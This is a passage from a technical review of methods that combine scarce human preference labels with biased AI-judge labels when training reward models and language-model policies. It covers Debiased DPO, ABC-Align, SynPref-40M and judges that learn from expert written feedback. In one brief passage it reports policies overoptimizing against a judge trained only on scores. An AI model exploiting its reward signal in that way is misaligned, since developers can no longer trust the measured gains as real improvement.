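where S/n is the lowest variance that any unbiased mixture can reach. In the win-rate example at 75 percent agreement, S/n is the variance in the last column of the table. If the judge's win rate is off by 1 percentage point, the best mixture makes 1,000 human labels worth about 3,800. If it is off by 5 points, they are worth about 1,430. But a developer with 1,000 human labels can measure the judge's bias only to within a standard error of 1.6 points, and so cannot tell a bias of 1 point from none. ABC-Align estimates the best mixture during training, and its advantage over unbiased methods is largest when the bias is small, which is also when the bias is hardest to measure.

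### What the experiments measured

The experiments with Debiased DPO used models in place of people. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels for summaries and dialogue, and a gold reward model supplied them for film reviews with a positive tone. The researchers deliberately biased each judge towards the first response for reviews, towards length for summaries, and towards text to which the judge itself assigned high probability for dialogue. The judges' labels then matched the trusted labels on 63 to 67 percent of pairs. A fifth of the labels were trusted, except in the last column.

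| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels | Debiased DPO | Trusted labels only, for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, gold reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, a GPT model | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, a GPT model | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The figures are win rates, measured against the starting model for reviews and against reference responses for the other tasks. The correction closed between 29 and 55 percent of the gap to full trusted labelling. On summaries, with Haiku as evaluator, it did slightly better with 10 percent trusted labels than mixing did with 30 percent. The GPT model supplied no labels, so using it as an evaluator reduces the circularity, though its preferences may resemble Haiku's. The density-ratio weights raised the win rate on summaries by about half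 a percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

These comparisons don't include a policy trained only on the small trusted set. At 63 percent agreement, the win-rate calculation implies that the plain correction is less precise than ignoring the AI labels. Debiased DPO clearly beat mixing, but it is unclear whether the AI labels contributed anything.

Pham and colleagues did include that baseline and used real human labels. They trained image generators on 1,250 human-labelled pairs and 3,750 pairs labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text. Qwen tended to undervalue photographic realism and agreed with people on about 83 percent of pairs in the study's main dataset. On PickScore, a learned measure of how much people like an image, the smaller generator scored 21.76 when trained on the human labels alone, 21.71 on the uncorrected mixture and 21.91 on the mixture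 with the correction. With human labels on all 5,000 pairs, it scored 21.88.

About 20 people then compared images without knowing which generator had made them. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected generator's images to the mixed one's 54 percent of the time overall and 57 percent for visual quality. They also preferred the images from full human labelling to the corrected generator's 54 percent of the time. The correction therefore helped, but it replaced the missing human labels less completely than the PickScore results suggest. On a second dataset, where Qwen agreed with people about 93 percent of the time, most differences in average scores were too small to distinguish from chance.

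Frankel and colleagues report larger gains, but their evidence is weaker. With trusted labels on 1 percent of pairs and AI labels that were wrong 20 percent of the time, a reward model trained with their method, ABC-Align, chose the preferred response in 77 percent of test pairs. An unbiased correction reached 70 percent and the trusted labels alone 64 percent. But the researchers made these AI labels by reversing correct ones at random, and random errors average out without any correction. ABC-Align still led when small reward models supplied the labels instead. Its lead was 4 percentage points with a model that agreed with the trusted labels 82 percent of the time. It also beat the trusted labels alone by 5 points when the AI labels came from an untrained model and were no better than guesses. Such labels carry no information about preferences, so part of the method's advantage must come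 from something other than the content of the AI labels, perhaps steadier training.

In the DPO experiment with ABC-Align, GPT-4's judgments from UltraFeedback stood in for human labels. ABC-Align reached 72 percent accuracy with 5 percent of those labels, while training on 30 percent of them alone reached 68 percent. No people judged the resulting policies.

### When a proxy saves expert labels

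There are other ways to use a biased source besides subtracting its error. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives sufficient conditions under which proxy data provably reduce the amount of expert data needed to learn the right policy. It also describes how to adapt a language model's architecture to benefit from proxy data. The approach is intended for fields such as medicine and law, which have a little expert data and plenty of weaker feedback.

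A biased proxy can help if its errors have a simple structure. Suppose a proxy sorts medical questions into the same 50 groups as a doctor would, but recommends the wrong kind of answer for many of them. The proxy's labels can teach a model the groups, and the doctor then has to correct 50 recommendations instead of thousands of answers. But if the proxy groups two questions that need different answers, correcting the group's recommendation will fix one answer and make the other wrong. A developer therefore has to know or test whether the proxy's groups match the doctor's, because improvement is guaranteed only if they do.

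### Human labels as guidance for a judge

SynPref-40M, the collection behind the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, uses human labels to direct the labelling instead of correcting a loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from about 40 million public preference pairs. In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on human ones. For every human-labelled pair, they then looked for similar unchecked pairs, up to

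8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 · (1 − p), rounded up

where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice. A mistake led to eight new pairs, and a correct choice made with 90 percent confidence led to one. Several language models labelled the new pairs after reading similar examples with human labels. This stage produced about a million pairs. A second stage, without people, used the resulting reward models and the same guided judges to filter the rest.

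The team measured each part's contribution in the first round by the average score on reward-model benchmarks. Filtering by unguided language models added 0.1 points, and filtering by people added 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

The way annotators worked mattered as much as having human annotators at all. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer would need, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines, code execution and AI assistants as well. The rules forbade annotators to rely entirely on a language model, but labels made with the help of AI assistants were not independent of AI. Benchmarks are also an imperfect test, as ActiveUltraFeedback found with this reward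 model's labels.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks where an expert can review only a small share of the output. Claude Opus models stood in for the expert. In one task Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and in the other Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment experiments. A copy of the model being trained served as the judge. At intervals during training, the expert wrote reviews of new responses, and the judge learned from these reviews.

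Putting the expert's guidance in the judge's prompt recovered at most about 35 percent of the improvement from having the expert score everything, with 30 to 50 times fewer reviews. Fine-tuning the judge on the reviews recovered about 80 percent of the improvement for stories, with up to 20 times fewer reviews, and all of it for experiment plans, with 10 times fewer. Even the smallest fine-tuning setup started with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 in each round.

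The written comments mattered more than the scores. A judge trained only on the expert's scores led to overoptimization within 200 steps in every round, even when it had as many reviews as the largest setup. A judge trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. A language model can explain its verdicts at length far more cheaply than a human expert can.

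### Where human labels are best spent

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing which pairs people label saves money. Ye and Benton picked examples for the judge's prompt from responses on which the judge gave inconsistent scores, or on which judge and expert disagreed most. Neither method was better than a random choice. SynPref-40M searched for pairs similar to those its reward model got wrong, but its 0.9-point gain combines the effects of that search and the human-labelled examples, so the benefit of the search alone is unknown.

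A calculation from survey sampling suggests a modest benefit from concentrating human labels on difficult pairs. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 5 percent of ordinary pairs, which make up 80 percent of the data, and on 40 percent of difficult pairs, which make up the rest. If its errors are equally likely in both directions, the best plan puts 41 percent of the human labels on the difficult pairs. A thousand labels allocated this way correct an average as precisely as 1,290 placed at random. The developer must weight each group by its share of the data, or the correction will overrepresent difficult pairs. Some labels must also go to pairs on which the judge seems reliable, because labeling only the pairs on which the judge is uncertain would miss its confident mistakes.

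Human labels are more useful for kinds of response that the AI judge consistently prefers and people clearly do not than for pairs of similar quality. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a reward model needs less data when the responses it compares differ clearly in quality and when the comparisons link many responses together. If the difference is clear, the reward model can misjudge both scores somewhat and still rank the pair correctly. Tao and Li's small labelling model mostly disagreed with people over responses of similar quality, so relabelling all its disagreements would have put much of the labelling effort into pairs where the choice hardly mattered.

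The human labels should also cover responses from the current policy. Labels on older responses have to be reweighted by density ratios, and these weights become less reliable as the policy moves away from those responses. For specialist questions, it may be better to pay for fewer labels and give annotators time, tools and a chance to discuss, since the researchers who made quick judgments in TASTE barely agreed with each other. On questions that the public ought to settle, people need to make the choices, no matter how accurate the AI judge is.

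The developer should keep some human judgments out of training and use them to check the finished policy against human preferences. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50 percent is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 9,600 comparisons.
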